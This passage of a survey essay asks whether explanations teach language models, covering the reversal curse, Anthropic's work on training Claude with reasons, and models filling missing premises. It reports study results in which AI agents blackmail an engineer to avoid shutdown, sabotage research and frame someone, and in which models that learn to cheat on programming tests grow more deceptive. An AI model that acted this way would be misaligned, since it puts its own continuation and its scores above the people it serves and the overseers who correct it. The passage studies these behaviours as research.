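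An invented case shows the second step. Suppose a model gives the statement "An open kettle of boiling water is safe near a baby" a probability of 0.6. It also recognizes that this would imply "Boiling water cannot burn a baby", to which it gives only 0.1. The four combinations are:

| Kettle is safe | Water cannot burn | Probability | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | yes |
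| true | false | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | no |
| false | true | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 | yes |
| false | false | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | yes |

The most probable combination is inconsistent, so the method picks the last one and drops the model's belief that the kettle is safe.

Akyürek and colleagues tested this on a small model, Llama-2-7B. Its accuracy in judging factual claims rose from 71.7% to 83.5%, although the model had written all the new training text itself. Before training, it accepted both claims in 34% of contradictory pairs, such as that the actress Zendaya grew up in the US and that she grew up in Scotland. After training, it accepted both in 19% of pairs.

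The model also had new facts to learn. If Rishi Sunak replaces Boris Johnson as prime minister, the name of the prime minister's wife changes too, but the learner can work this out only if it already holds the connecting premise about whom Sunak married. After ordinary fine-tuning on ten new facts, the model answered 0.7% of such questions correctly. When it also trained on direct consequences of the new facts, it answered 20% correctly. When it first recalled related background knowledge and combined this with the new facts, it answered 42% correctly. So it held many of the connecting premises but used them only when the procedure made it recall them. With 1,000 new facts, the best version answered 15% correctly.

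Accuracy rose from 2% to 48% on reversed questions about parents and children, but reached only 11% and 16% on two other sets of reversed facts.

In this procedure, as in EBL, the learner works out a consequence and stores it. By Dietterich's standard, much of this is symbol-level learning. Minton's utility problem matters less here, because fine-tuning changes the weights without adding rules that the model must test one by one. But the model stores only the consequences that someone had it generate, and Akyürek and colleagues went only one step beyond each starting statement.

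Other researchers have tried to remove the reversal curse more directly. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed but names kept intact. They argue that more text would not be enough, because most facts are rare however much text a model is trained on. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, changed the training data of a one-billion-parameter model and raised its success on reversed facts from almost zero to 50%. This shows that the failure is not inherent in such models, although the change only partly fixed it.

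### Facts that a model stores but does not recall

Larger and more recent models hold far more facts, and they can also reason at length before they answer. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They distinguish between storing a fact and knowing it:

- A model has *encoded* a fact if it can usually supply the missing detail when it sees the passage that originally led up to it. Success on either of two such tests is enough.
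- A model *knows* a fact if it usually answers all of four questions correctly, two in each direction and with different wordings.

The best models had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall 25% to 33% without reasoning first. The test for knowing a fact is strict, since a model that could answer in only one direction would fail it.

Reversed questions remained harder than direct ones. But when the models chose from several answers, they picked the right one equally well in both directions. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the reversal curse is largely a failure to recall knowledge that the models often have. Their reading is more optimistic than that of Berglund and colleagues, but the two studies tested different things. Training data may state a fact about a real person in both orders, whereas GPT-3 was trained on each invented fact in only one.

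Reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the models had encoded but could not recall directly. Extra computation helped these models, as it helps an EBL program, but they still could not recall some of the facts they had stored.

The researchers also chose hard facts on purpose, leaving out any that a model could easily guess. Recall was much better for popular subjects than for obscure ones, often by more than 25 percentage points. The facts that boiling water burns and that loud noises wake babies must be among the best known, so a current model would probably recall them at a far higher rate than the Wikipedia figures.

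A teacher's reason may also help with recall. For an EBL program with enough time, the hint "tungsten" only made a derivation quicker to find. But a language model told "because the baby is in the room" might recall a rule it otherwise couldn't, much as the original passage brought back the facts in these tests.

### A theory that nobody can read

Missing common knowledge used to be the main obstacle, but it is now much less serious. Few people would write a kitchen robot's rules about spills and burns by hand when GPT-4 could draft most of a household's rules in 2023 and people could correct the rest in plain English. The robot still has to learn facts that no general text contains, such as that this kettle has a whistle or that the baby has just fallen asleep, from the parent or its own sensors.

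When a language model supplies the domain theory, it is harder to find out what the theory contains and what the robot will derive from it. Anyone could search the old robot's three rules for the word "noise", and a missing rule could leave a visible gap in the derivation. A language model can fill that gap with a rule it makes up, as the models did in the Prolog tests, so a finished derivation no longer shows that the theory was adequate.

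Cn(T) is also less useful as a limit. It sets no limit at all for a model that accepts contradictory statements. And a model that fails to reverse a fact it has just learned does not reach even the nearest parts of its closure. In practice, what it can learn from an explanation depends on which of its rules the words bring up and how it happens to combine them. (Training on reasons can change this, and a model may also settle on a reason that the speaker does not have.)

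The parent could ask the robot whether a whistling kettle would wake a baby, and it would almost certainly answer yes. But that question mentions the whistle, a cue the original request lacked. A better test would be to repeat the original request in several wordings and see whether the robot chooses the pan or the noisy machine. This would show what the robot had learned about soup, but the parent would have to test separately what it would do with a blender or a vacuum cleaner.

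## Experiments on whether explanations teach language models

Suppose the kitchen robot runs on a language model that already has information about burns, noise and babies. The explanation "because the baby is in the room" might still give it a new fact, or might only identify which of its many possible concerns about kettles applies.

Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, distinguish two ways an explanation can help a machine learning model. It can supply information that is missing from both the model's input and its stored knowledge. It can also specify the task more exactly, which helps the model choose among the solutions it could learn. They add that on some tasks people may be unable to give a large model any explanation containing information it doesn't already have or couldn't infer.

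### An invented counting task

To control exactly what their explanations contained, Hase and Bansal made up a task about counting. Each example is a sequence of 20 numbers, and the model has to decide whether one particular number appears more often than another. The first two numbers in the sequence determine which pair to compare, but the rule is arbitrary. In one example, the sequence begins with 962 and 1, which means "compare the 80s with the 40s". If it began with 962 and 2, the model would have to compare the 17s with the 27s. The explanation is a list of five numbers:

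```
962, 80, 40, 17, 27
```

The model, RoBERTa, was trained on 5,000 sequences with 500 different opening numbers. Without explanations, its accuracy was about 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. When it could look up the explanations of other sequences, its accuracy rose above 98%. Training on 50,000 sequences without explanations raised accuracy only to 87%. The explanations clearly added information, since RoBERTa could not have learned the meaning of 962 from its pretraining text.

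Hase and Bansal then tried the same method on three existing datasets with explanations written by people, and found no significant improvement on any of them. In one dataset, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, the model is given a sentence about a baby playing with a guitar and the claim "A blonde baby", with the explanation "Not all babies are blonde." RoBERTa had probably learned that already, which could explain the result. But Hase and Bansal list six conditions their method needs, several of them about finding the right explanation, and they do not know which one failed.

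In another version of the counting task, the two pairs always agreed during training, so that whenever there were more 80s than 40s there were also more 17s than 27s. Nobody could tell from the examples alone which pair mattered. The explanation now listed only the relevant pair. A person who saw "80, 40" next to each sequence would probably infer that this pair mattered, but RoBERTa did not. On test sequences where the pairs could disagree, it was right about 75% of the time, the score it would get by answering "yes" whenever either pair qualified. It did no better when the pairs varied independently in training, although it could then use explanations that listed both pairs.

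Hase and Bansal point out that RoBERTa received the hint as just two more numbers at the end of a list of numbers. They conclude that an explanation can settle such a tie only if the model can already interpret it. In the formula Cn(T + w), w is the content the learner gets from the words, and here it got almost none. Hase and Bansal expected larger models to learn to interpret explanations during their general training. Such models would need fewer explanations that supply missing facts, but would benefit more from explanations of what someone wants them to do.

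### Early tests with larger models

The first results with larger models were mixed. Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, gave four models prompts that contained solved examples, with or without an explanation of each answer. Their simplest questions listed facts such as "Danielle is a student" and "Mary hangs out with Danielle", and asked who hangs out with a student. The models had these accuracies:

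| Model | No explanations | Explanation before the answer | Explanation after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 40.5% | 29.6% | 40.2% |
| GPT-3 | 49.5% | 47.1% | 51.3% |
| InstructGPT | 54.8% | 58.5% | 53.6% |
| text-davinci-002 | 72.0% | 86.9% | 81.1% |

Only text-davinci-002 improved much. It also improved on two harder sets of questions, by about five and six points, but only when it wrote an explanation before each answer. When it wrote the explanation afterwards, its accuracy on those questions hardly changed, even though the explanations in the prompt had the same content. So on the harder questions, it seems to have gained from working through the steps rather than from the content of the explanations in the prompt.

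The models' own explanations were often false. When InstructGPT answered the simple questions and then explained its answers, its explanations supported the answers 95% of the time but matched the facts in the prompt only 52% of the time.

### Training Claude on better reasons

More recent experiments put the explanations into a model's training. In 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published tests in which an AI agent could do something harmful to reach its goal or avoid being shut down. In the best-known test, the agent reads a company's email and learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Some models blackmailed him. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's short summary of its later work, gives a blackmail rate of up to 96% for Claude Opus 4.

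In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option 22% of the time on average across three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. To lower this rate, they had Claude write many similar situations and respond to them, kept about 10,000 responses in which it behaved well, and trained Sonnet 4 on these. Although the training situations closely resembled the tests, the rate fell only to 15%.

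They then generated new responses with a short instruction in the prompt, and removed the instruction before training. In the best version, they asked the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. The model behaved well in both sets, but in the new one it spent more effort on its ethical obligations. Training on the new responses lowered the rate to about 3%. The result was similar when every set had 8,000 responses, so the amount of data does not explain the drop.

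Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. Their evidence supports a slightly weaker claim, because the original responses contained reasons too. In one of them, the model argues at length that a rival system will cause accidents, then refuses to sabotage it because doing so would compromise its own integrity. So the experiment compared better reasoning with worse reasoning, and the instruction may have improved the responses in other ways.

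One possibility is that any extra text about a decision helps. A control from a different kind of task counts against this. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) reports on small models for images and text whose developers wanted them to match human judgments. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) compares several kinds of training data:

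| Training data | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 56.6% | 53.4% |
| People's choices alone | 56.2% | not tested |
| Choices with generic reasoning | not tested | 47.6% |
| One word for the consideration behind each choice | not tested | 42.8% |
| Full explanation in terms of that consideration | 59.3% | 56.8% |

The gains are only about three points, but generic reasoning made the smaller model worse, as did giving the right consideration without explaining how it led to the choice.

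### Advice about someone else's dilemma

Kutasov and colleagues' most efficient training data consisted of conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and asks Claude for advice. These conversations did not resemble the tests at all. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to cut off more of the network without human approval. Claude goes through the considerations, suggests ways to speed up approval, and leaves the decision to the people responsible for the grid.

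This set contained only 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words), but it worked as well as 85 million tokens of situations like those in the tests:

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Harmful option chosen |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Situations like the tests, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
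| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

A model that had only memorized how to behave in the tests would gain nothing from advice about a power grid. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. This is good evidence that the model learned something general, though that could be either a new principle or a readiness to apply principles it already had.

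The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. After Claude drafted each response, a new instance of Claude compared it with the relevant part of Anthropic's guidelines and rewrote it. Without this step, the rate was 19%, hardly lower than with no extra training. Yet Claude had been told to follow the same guidelines when writing the drafts, so they probably contained plenty of reasons. Kutasov and colleagues do not report what the rewriting changed, so we cannot tell whether it improved the reasons or the advice itself.

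Anthropic was also testing its own method on its own models, mostly with tests it had designed. It reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5's score is weak evidence, because Anthropic had trained that model on situations like the test. It trained Sonnet 4.5 the same way, and that model almost never blackmailed anyone, but in less familiar situations it still misbehaved more often than later models.

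Outsiders can no longer learn much from the public versions of these tests. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports rerunning the blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario on models from four companies. None of the models took the harmful option even without the method under study, so the rerun could not show whether the method helped. The researchers suspect that companies now train their models to refuse these well-known scenarios.

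### Documents that explain a value

In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, a long description of the character and values it wants its models to have. Anthropic explains most of its rules there and hopes that Claude will usually understand its situation well enough to "construct any rules we might come up with itself". If Claude could do this, the rules would follow from what it already knew together with the facts and priorities in the document, so stating them separately would let it deduce nothing new. Anthropic also expects a model to generalize better from rules it understands than from rules given without reasons.

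Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about this constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. The models' blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% with a large set of both, although the stories were not about blackmail.

Model Spec Midtraining, a related method, first trains a model on made-up memos, blog posts and reports that discuss the model's intended values, then on examples of how to behave. Chloe Li and colleagues developed it in the Anthropic Fellows Program, and several of them also worked on *Teaching Claude Why*, so their results are not an independent check on Anthropic's. The Decoder's article *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes the main experiments.

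In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of a model on the same cheese preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie de Meaux. They had first trained one copy on documents that attributed these preferences to pro-American values, and the other on documents that attributed them to a concern for affordability. After both stages of training, the first copy gave more pro-American answers to questions about policy, and the second favored accessible things in areas such as art and fashion.

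The models were reasoning from an effect to its cause, or at least behaving as if they were:

```
from the documents:   pro-American values lead to a preference for cream cheese
from the examples:    I prefer cream cheese
conclusion:           I hold pro-American values
```

This is abduction, and it needs the first line as a connecting premise. Li and colleagues found that documents have to present the behaviour as a consequence of the value, and that merely mentioning the two together is not enough. This is somewhat surprising, since one might expect a system that learns to predict text to associate any two topics that often appear together.

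The same researchers also tested the method in scenarios where an agent learns that someone will shut it down. It lowered the average rate of harmful behaviour from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B and from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B, both open models. With deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains a model to reason about its written rules before answering, the rates were 14% and 48%, respectively.

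Li and colleagues also compared lists of rules with and without the values behind them, and the models generalized better when they had the values. With rules alone, a model might take a correct rule that requires it to prevent irreversible actions and wrongly infer that it must prevent its own deletion. A reason such as "irreversible actions can harm people who have no way to undo them" would make that conclusion harder to reach, because the model would have to show who its deletion would harm. However, very general principles, such as "behave like an ethical human", worked less well than concrete guidance.

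### The same rules with different reasons

A later experiment failed to find the same benefit. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, on three versions of a constitution. All three contained the same five rules, which told the model to avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America and prefer certain cheeses. Only the reasons differed:

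- **Bare rules:** the constitution gave no reason.
- **Assigned rules:** the model should follow the rules because its constitution assigned them.
- **Rules with a value:** the model should follow the other four rules because doing so served American interests.

The models had learned these reasons. When the researchers asked the models why they had made a choice, the one with assigned rules cited its constitution, and the one with the value cited benefits to America. But their behaviour hardly differed. On the test of harmful behaviour by agents, the model with the value did slightly better than the other two, but no better than gpt-oss-20b had before this training.

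Khursheed and colleagues then trained each model further in ways that rewarded breaking the rules. All three models broke them about equally often. They were also about equally likely to generate arguments that the harm rule did not cover the request. Li and colleagues had reduced this kind of reinterpretation by giving reasons.

The two results do not directly contradict each other. Li and colleagues did not test whether their models held up under later training in the opposite direction. Khursheed and colleagues used one small model and trained it only once on each constitution, so they could easily have missed a modest difference. The reasons in their constitutions were also odd. The third version's reason for avoiding harm was that America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI. A model trained on what people write about weapons and fraud already has much better reasons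 to avoid harm, so the new one may have been redundant at best.

Other groups have also found limits to training on documents. Khursheed and colleagues cite Baines and colleagues, who found that a small amount of conflicting training data erased the effects. They also cite Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI, who found that some effects faded during later training in other skills. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents lasted through further training, but the further training rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged.

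### New premises or a choice among old ones

These experiments leave open what an explanation does to the model. It might add knowledge, as the fact about explosive blocks did for Instructo-Soar. Or it might select among values and concepts that the model already has, as the hint "tungsten" selected among derivations. (In Dietterich's terms, adding is learning at the knowledge level, while selecting can be closer to symbol-level learning.) The two readings predict different results:

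| What the explanation contains | If explanations add knowledge | If explanations select |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | A large gain, because the model lacks them | Little gain, because there is nothing to select |
| A familiar value | Little gain | A large gain from little data |
| An unfamiliar value | The model can learn it from a description | The model settles on the nearest familiar value |

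For facts, the first reading is clearly right at least some of the time, because RoBERTa could not have selected the meaning of 962 from what it already knew. Kutasov and colleagues also found that models recalled the constitution's contents better after training on documents than after training on the same information as conversations. They suggest that models are used to learning facts from documents, while conversations mostly teach them how to use what they know.

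For familiar values, the evidence favours selection. Three million tokens is tiny for a model like Sonnet 4 and seems too little to teach it ethics. More importantly, Sonnet 4 wrote the advice itself. With the right section of the constitution in its prompt, it could already produce the reasoning that the researchers then trained it to use without that section. The constitution supplied some of the content, but the model must already have had most of what it needed.

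Another of Kutasov and colleagues' results suggests the same thing. In a variant of the sabotage test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the assistant in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Changing the name can change which character the model takes itself to be playing, and so which of its stored values it applies, without adding any knowledge about right and wrong. Kutasov and colleagues think the model was falling back on the behaviour of AI systems in fiction, which would also explain why stories about well-behaved AI systems helped.

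The cheese experiment involved both processes. Few people think liking cream cheese is a sign of patriotism, so the models had to learn that connection from the documents. But the models already had a concept of pro-American values and of the opinions about trade or defence that go with them, so the cheese examples only had to select that set of opinions.

A small invented calculation shows how the two can work together. Suppose that the model at first gives a probability of 0.1 to the hypothesis that it should speak as someone with pro-American values. If cheese has nothing to do with those values, examples about cheese leave the probability at 0.1. Now suppose the documents teach it that someone with these values would make each cheese choice with a probability of 0.9, and anyone else with a probability of 0.5. After five such choices, Bayes' rule gives:

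```
P(pro-American | five choices) = (0.1 × 0.9⁵) / (0.1 × 0.9⁵ + 0.9 × 0.5⁵)
                               ≈ 0.68
```

The documents added the two conditional probabilities, and the examples then selected the hypothesis. But if the model had no concept of pro-American values, the hypothesis would have started with a probability of 0 and stayed there, like the noise reading for the burn-only robot.

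Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, came closest to testing the two readings separately. Earlier research had found that models which learn to cheat on programming tests can become worse in other ways, such as deceiving users, presumably because their training text links cheating with bad character. Jose and Stastny tried to break that link in a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 by training it on about 56,000 documents explaining that such cheating is acceptable because it helps developers find and fix weaknesses in their tests.

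Judging by its answers, the model accepted the explanation. It spoke well of cheating, applied the idea to related questions and defended it in debates. But when it then learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than a model that had never read the documents. On a misalignment scale from 0 to 1, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 in repeated runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the model without the documents. By contrast, stating in the prompt during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented the misalignment.

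Jose and Stastny also tried to create a link that the model did not have. They wrote about 19,000 documents which claimed that models that cheat tend to judge actions by their consequences. After reading these and then learning to cheat, the model gave such judgments much more often. Neither the documents nor the cheating had this effect alone, so the documents seem to have worked as a connecting premise:

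```
from the documents:        models that cheat judge actions by their consequences
from the later training:   this model cheats
result:                    this model judges actions by their consequences
```

Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add new associations fairly predictably but have trouble overriding old ones. This is expected if training on an explanation mostly adds to what the model has already learned. Robo-Soar also kept its old rule in memory, but its new rule overrode it, whereas the statement that cheating is acceptable apparently did not override what the model had already learned about people and machines that cheat.

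Jose and Stastny used only one model, and they admit that the distinction between new and old associations is a simplification. The documents about acceptable cheating also created a new association between cheating and helpfulness. With many more documents, or more specific ones, the model might also have lost the old association.

Even the new association used familiar ideas, since judging actions by their consequences is one of the best-known positions in ethics. Pro-American values and affordability are familiar too. To test the last row of the table, researchers would need to compare a value the model has never read about with a familiar one, using the same number of documents for each.

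For example, a family might object to open water near a sleeping child because they believe dreams can fall into it. If the robot could learn this value from an explanation, it would take a vase of flowers out of the nursery. If it could only select among familiar values, it would probably decide the family was worried about spills and put a heavy, stable bowl of water beside the cot.

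## When a language model assumes reasons the speaker does not hold

The robot that put a bowl of water beside the cot would have no sign that it had misunderstood the family, because the bowl was consistent with the reason it had found for their objection. A symbolic learner with no rules about dreams or spills could not have derived the objection, so it could have asked why, as Instructo-Soar did about green blocks. A language model's training text covers so much about water and babies that the model can nearly always produce a plausible reason. A missing premise may therefore go unnoticed because another takes its place.

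A small theory can also complete the wrong derivation, as the burn-only robot did, but only if it contains a wrong rule that happens to fit. That is more likely in a large theory. Suppose that each rule unrelated to the speaker's real reason has a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing the derivation anyway. If the learner has n such rules and they are independent, the chance that at least one of them fits is:

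```
1 − 0.999^n
```

This comes to 0.3% for three rules, about 10% for 100 and more than 99.9% for 10,000. The numbers are invented and real rules are not independent, but the calculation shows why a learner with very broad knowledge should rarely have a gap.

### Gaps that something fills

Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, tested whether models overlook missing information more often when they have something to put in its place. He added an unsupported premise to each question in a set of maths problems. One problem asked for a total in dollars but contained no prices. When the question began "Given that Jones was born in Ohio", the model replied that the problem contained no financial information. When it began "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3", the model multiplied 14 by $3 and answered $42.

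The results for four fairly small models, with 150 questions of each kind, were:

| Model | Noted the gap, useless premise | Noted the gap, usable premise |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 85% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89% | 74% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 91% | 79% |

Madiraju accepts that $42 is a reasonable answer, since people are entitled to say "suppose the price is $3". Another of his tests, on one model, avoids this difficulty. He took a partly worked solution and either deleted a number or replaced it with a wrong one, which the model could have checked against the original problem. When he made the change late in the solution, the model still reached the right answer 98% of the time after a deletion, but only 35% of the time after a replacement.

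These results partly contradict the hypothesis, because even small models noticed most gaps when nothing usable was available. But the researcher supplied the extra premise here, whereas the model would have to come up with it in the kitchen example.

Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, studied models that do supply the premise themselves. They gave four models people's rankings of single items, then asked questions the rankings did not always settle. Suppose a parent ranks tea above soup, soup above bread, and bread above crackers. We cannot tell from this whether the parent would prefer tea with crackers or soup with bread.

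On questions like this, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and gpt-oss-120b almost always chose the bundle that contained the top-ranked item, even when that bundle held one item and the other held 20. Only a few responses mentioned that this was an assumption.

The models did not always behave this way. When a question required following a chain of comparisons, GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b sometimes stopped too early and reported no answer when there was one. Offering "not enough information" as a choice helped on some tasks, but on these chains it also led Claude to pick that option when the rankings determined the answer. The results on the bundle questions still fit the hypothesis well, although those questions concern rankings and not the reasons behind them.

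### Facts that only the speaker has

When only the speaker knows a fact, such as that the baby has just fallen asleep, a model has to ask for it or guess.

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, examined this choice in deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports. They collected questions that three junior researchers had asked an agent and then reworded because the answer was unsatisfactory. In 176 of 203 cases, the final version added information, such as a time period, a technical term or the kind of answer wanted. Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three existing tests and scored the agents' answers by how well they met the needs expressed in the full question.

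These are the results for one test, with all three kinds of information removed:

| Agent | Score, full question | Score, vague question | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 0.61 | 0.22 | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.84 | 0.33 | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

One question was about using the drug tranexamic acid to treat bleeding after a tonsil operation. Without the mention of tonsils, DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. The vaguer questions did not make the agents' citations significantly less accurate, so a reader who checked the sources would not have discovered the misunderstanding.

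The agents' search terms also drew less on the user's question and more on words that appeared in neither the question nor the documents found so far. Wen and colleagues think these words came from the model's stored knowledge, which suggests that the agents were using what they learned in training to fill in missing information.

Removing only the user's preferences usually did little harm to the answers. This is only partly reassuring, because "preferences" here meant requirements such as a comparison of strengths and weaknesses, not a person's reasons for wanting something. GPT-5.4 asked about missing preferences in at most 2.1% of runs. Stating an assumption did not reliably help either. Missing information often harmed answers that stated an assumption more than answers that didn't, perhaps because agents state assumptions when a question is especially vague.

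Models sometimes fail to ask about ambiguities they can identify. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When simply asked the question, no model requested clarification more than about 5% of the time. However, the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so the 60% to 80% figure overstates how well they recognized ambiguity.

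Retrieved documents made the models even less likely to ask. This resembles Madiraju's result, since the documents gave the models something to answer with but could not show which film the user meant.

*PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would find out what a particular person wanted from an explanation. Simulated users had hidden preferences, such as plain language or reassurance, and revealed them only when asked. The 21 models could ask questions over five turns but asked only 1.42 on average. In 29% of cases, trying to tailor the answer to the user made it suit them worse than a generic one.

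How often a model should ask depends on what a mistake would cost. If p is the probability that the model has the wrong reading, L is the loss from acting on it and c is the cost of bothering the person, then asking is worthwhile when:

```
p × L > c
```

If a mistake is 5 times as bad as asking a question, the model should ask when p is above 20%. If a mistake is 100 times as bad, it should ask when p is above 1%. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) describes tests of five agent configurations given vague instructions for managing computer systems. When the instruction left the target unclear, agents often acted on the wrong one, and cues about how far the damage could spread only weakly affected what they did.

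### Whose values fill the gap

If a speaker leaves out a value, a language model may supply one that is common in its training data but that the speaker does not share. Suppose a woman tells an assistant, "I'm turning down the job in Lagos because my mother is against it." The assistant might treat the mother's opinion as an obstacle and suggest ways to stand up to her. But the sentence also fits a woman who considers her mother's approval part of a good decision and would rather have help finding a job that both of them like.

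Early work on this question concentrated on the United States. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023) compared models' opinions with those of American demographic groups. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) extends the comparison to other countries using the World Values Survey, in which people around the world answer the same questions. The models' opinions were closer to those of people in the United States, Canada and Chile than to those of people in Myanmar or Egypt. In more than 82% of 240 cases, changing the language of the prompt brought the models' answers closer to the opinions of that language's speakers.

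A more recent audit used personal dilemmas, which are closer to the conversation about the job. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compares 840 responses from Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini with survey results from ten countries. On the audit's scale, the responses were on average 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers. The difference was 1.85 points for Nigeria and 0.82 for India. It was larger in dilemmas about marriage and gender roles but reversed in those about authority at work.

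Telling the models which country the person came from had a large effect but did not always correct the bias. For Japan, the responses were 0.43 points less individualist than the survey answers, apparently because the models relied on a traditional stereotype. Even with an accurate national average, the assistant would not know what this woman thinks of her mother's opinion.

Both studies measured the values that models express, not the reasons that models attribute to other people. A model could give individualist advice and still recognize that the speaker had other priorities. But if the speaker does not state those priorities, the model has to fill them in, plausibly from these biases.

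### When the stated reason sounds wrong

Sometimes the speaker does state the premise, but it conflicts with what the model learned in training. Suppose a parent says, "Bring the kettle, not the flask, because the baby is in the room." The flask has a loose cap that the baby could swallow, while the kettle is empty and has no small parts. A model that associates kettles with burns might decide the parent mixed up the two words and bring the flask.

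Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, found mistakes like this in maths problems and puzzles. They changed 164 familiar problems so that the usual solution no longer worked. In one, a pair of rabbits was "permanently infertile", so the number of rabbits should never change. A reasoning model took this to mean temporary infertility and returned to the well-known puzzle in which the rabbits keep breeding. In another case, a model was told that a puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi and treated this as a typing error.

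To separate failing to follow a changed condition from misreading it, Jang and colleagues calculated accuracy only for attempts in which the model had registered the change. On problems adapted from a mathematics competition, QwQ-32B, which is trained to reason at length, was right in 49% of these attempts, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a similar model without that training, was right in 59%. QwQ registered the condition more often but followed it less often when it did, although the margins of error overlap because there were only 34 problems.

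With simpler statements, the opposite problem is more common. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports tests in which the prompt contained a single source and no reminder of what the model had learned before. Four of the five models followed that source about 94% to 100% of the time. *Task Matters* (2025) describes models that kept using trained knowledge when the task required them to rely only on the text. They also kept using the text when told to ignore it, though less so when the text was implausible.

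A model will probably accept "the baby is asleep", since nothing in its training makes that unlikely. An unusual reason is riskier because the model may treat it as a slip. But people do misspeak, so a robot that took every sentence literally would sometimes bring the wrong vessel. These studies used maths, puzzles and factual questions, so they do not show how often a model would override someone's reason for wanting something.

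### When a model should ask

The best evidence against the hypothesis comes from tests that let the model ask questions. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave models 4,320 tasks, such as choosing an apartment or scheduling a meeting. The model had enough information to act in half of them, and in the rest it needed either to ask about a preference or objective or to propose changing a constraint that made the task impossible.

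GPT-6 Astra made the right decision 92.6% of the time. Of its 321 errors, 303 were on tasks where it should simply have acted. The other 18 were on the 2,160 tasks that required a question or a changed constraint, an error rate below 1%. Claude 5 Sonnet also intervened too often.

A current model can very reliably recognize a missing premise when the prompt tells it to consider whether one is missing, but this does not show that it would do so in an ordinary conversation. Even with such a prompt, the wording made a large difference. In a further test with matched pairs of tasks, Astra got both tasks right in 77% of pairs under the original instructions and in 98% when the instructions specified exactly what the response had to contain.

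The rule behind these tasks is also useful in the kitchen. For each possible reading of the request, the robot lists the acceptable actions. If some action is acceptable under every reading, the robot can take it without asking:

| Choice | If the reason is burns | If the reason is noise | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flask or kettle | flask | flask | bring the flask |
| Soup machine or pan | machine | pan | ask |

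The robot can use this rule to determine when it can act, but not what it has learned. After bringing the flask, it still can't determine whether to store a rule about hot vessels or one about loud ones. It should keep both readings until it has to decide between them, as in the choice about soup.

*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) reports that people working on a shared task rarely asked about ambiguous wording directly. Often the speaker seemed to have left the wording vague for brevity, and more detail would not have helped with the task. A robot that asked about every missing detail would tire parents, who might stop giving it reasons.

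Stronger models may be better at choosing what to ask without such a menu. In an example from *ClarEval* (2026), coding models received an instruction to organize a list. GPT-5 Coder asked whether "organize" meant "sort", while a weaker model chose ascending order without asking.

### What the model remembers about a person

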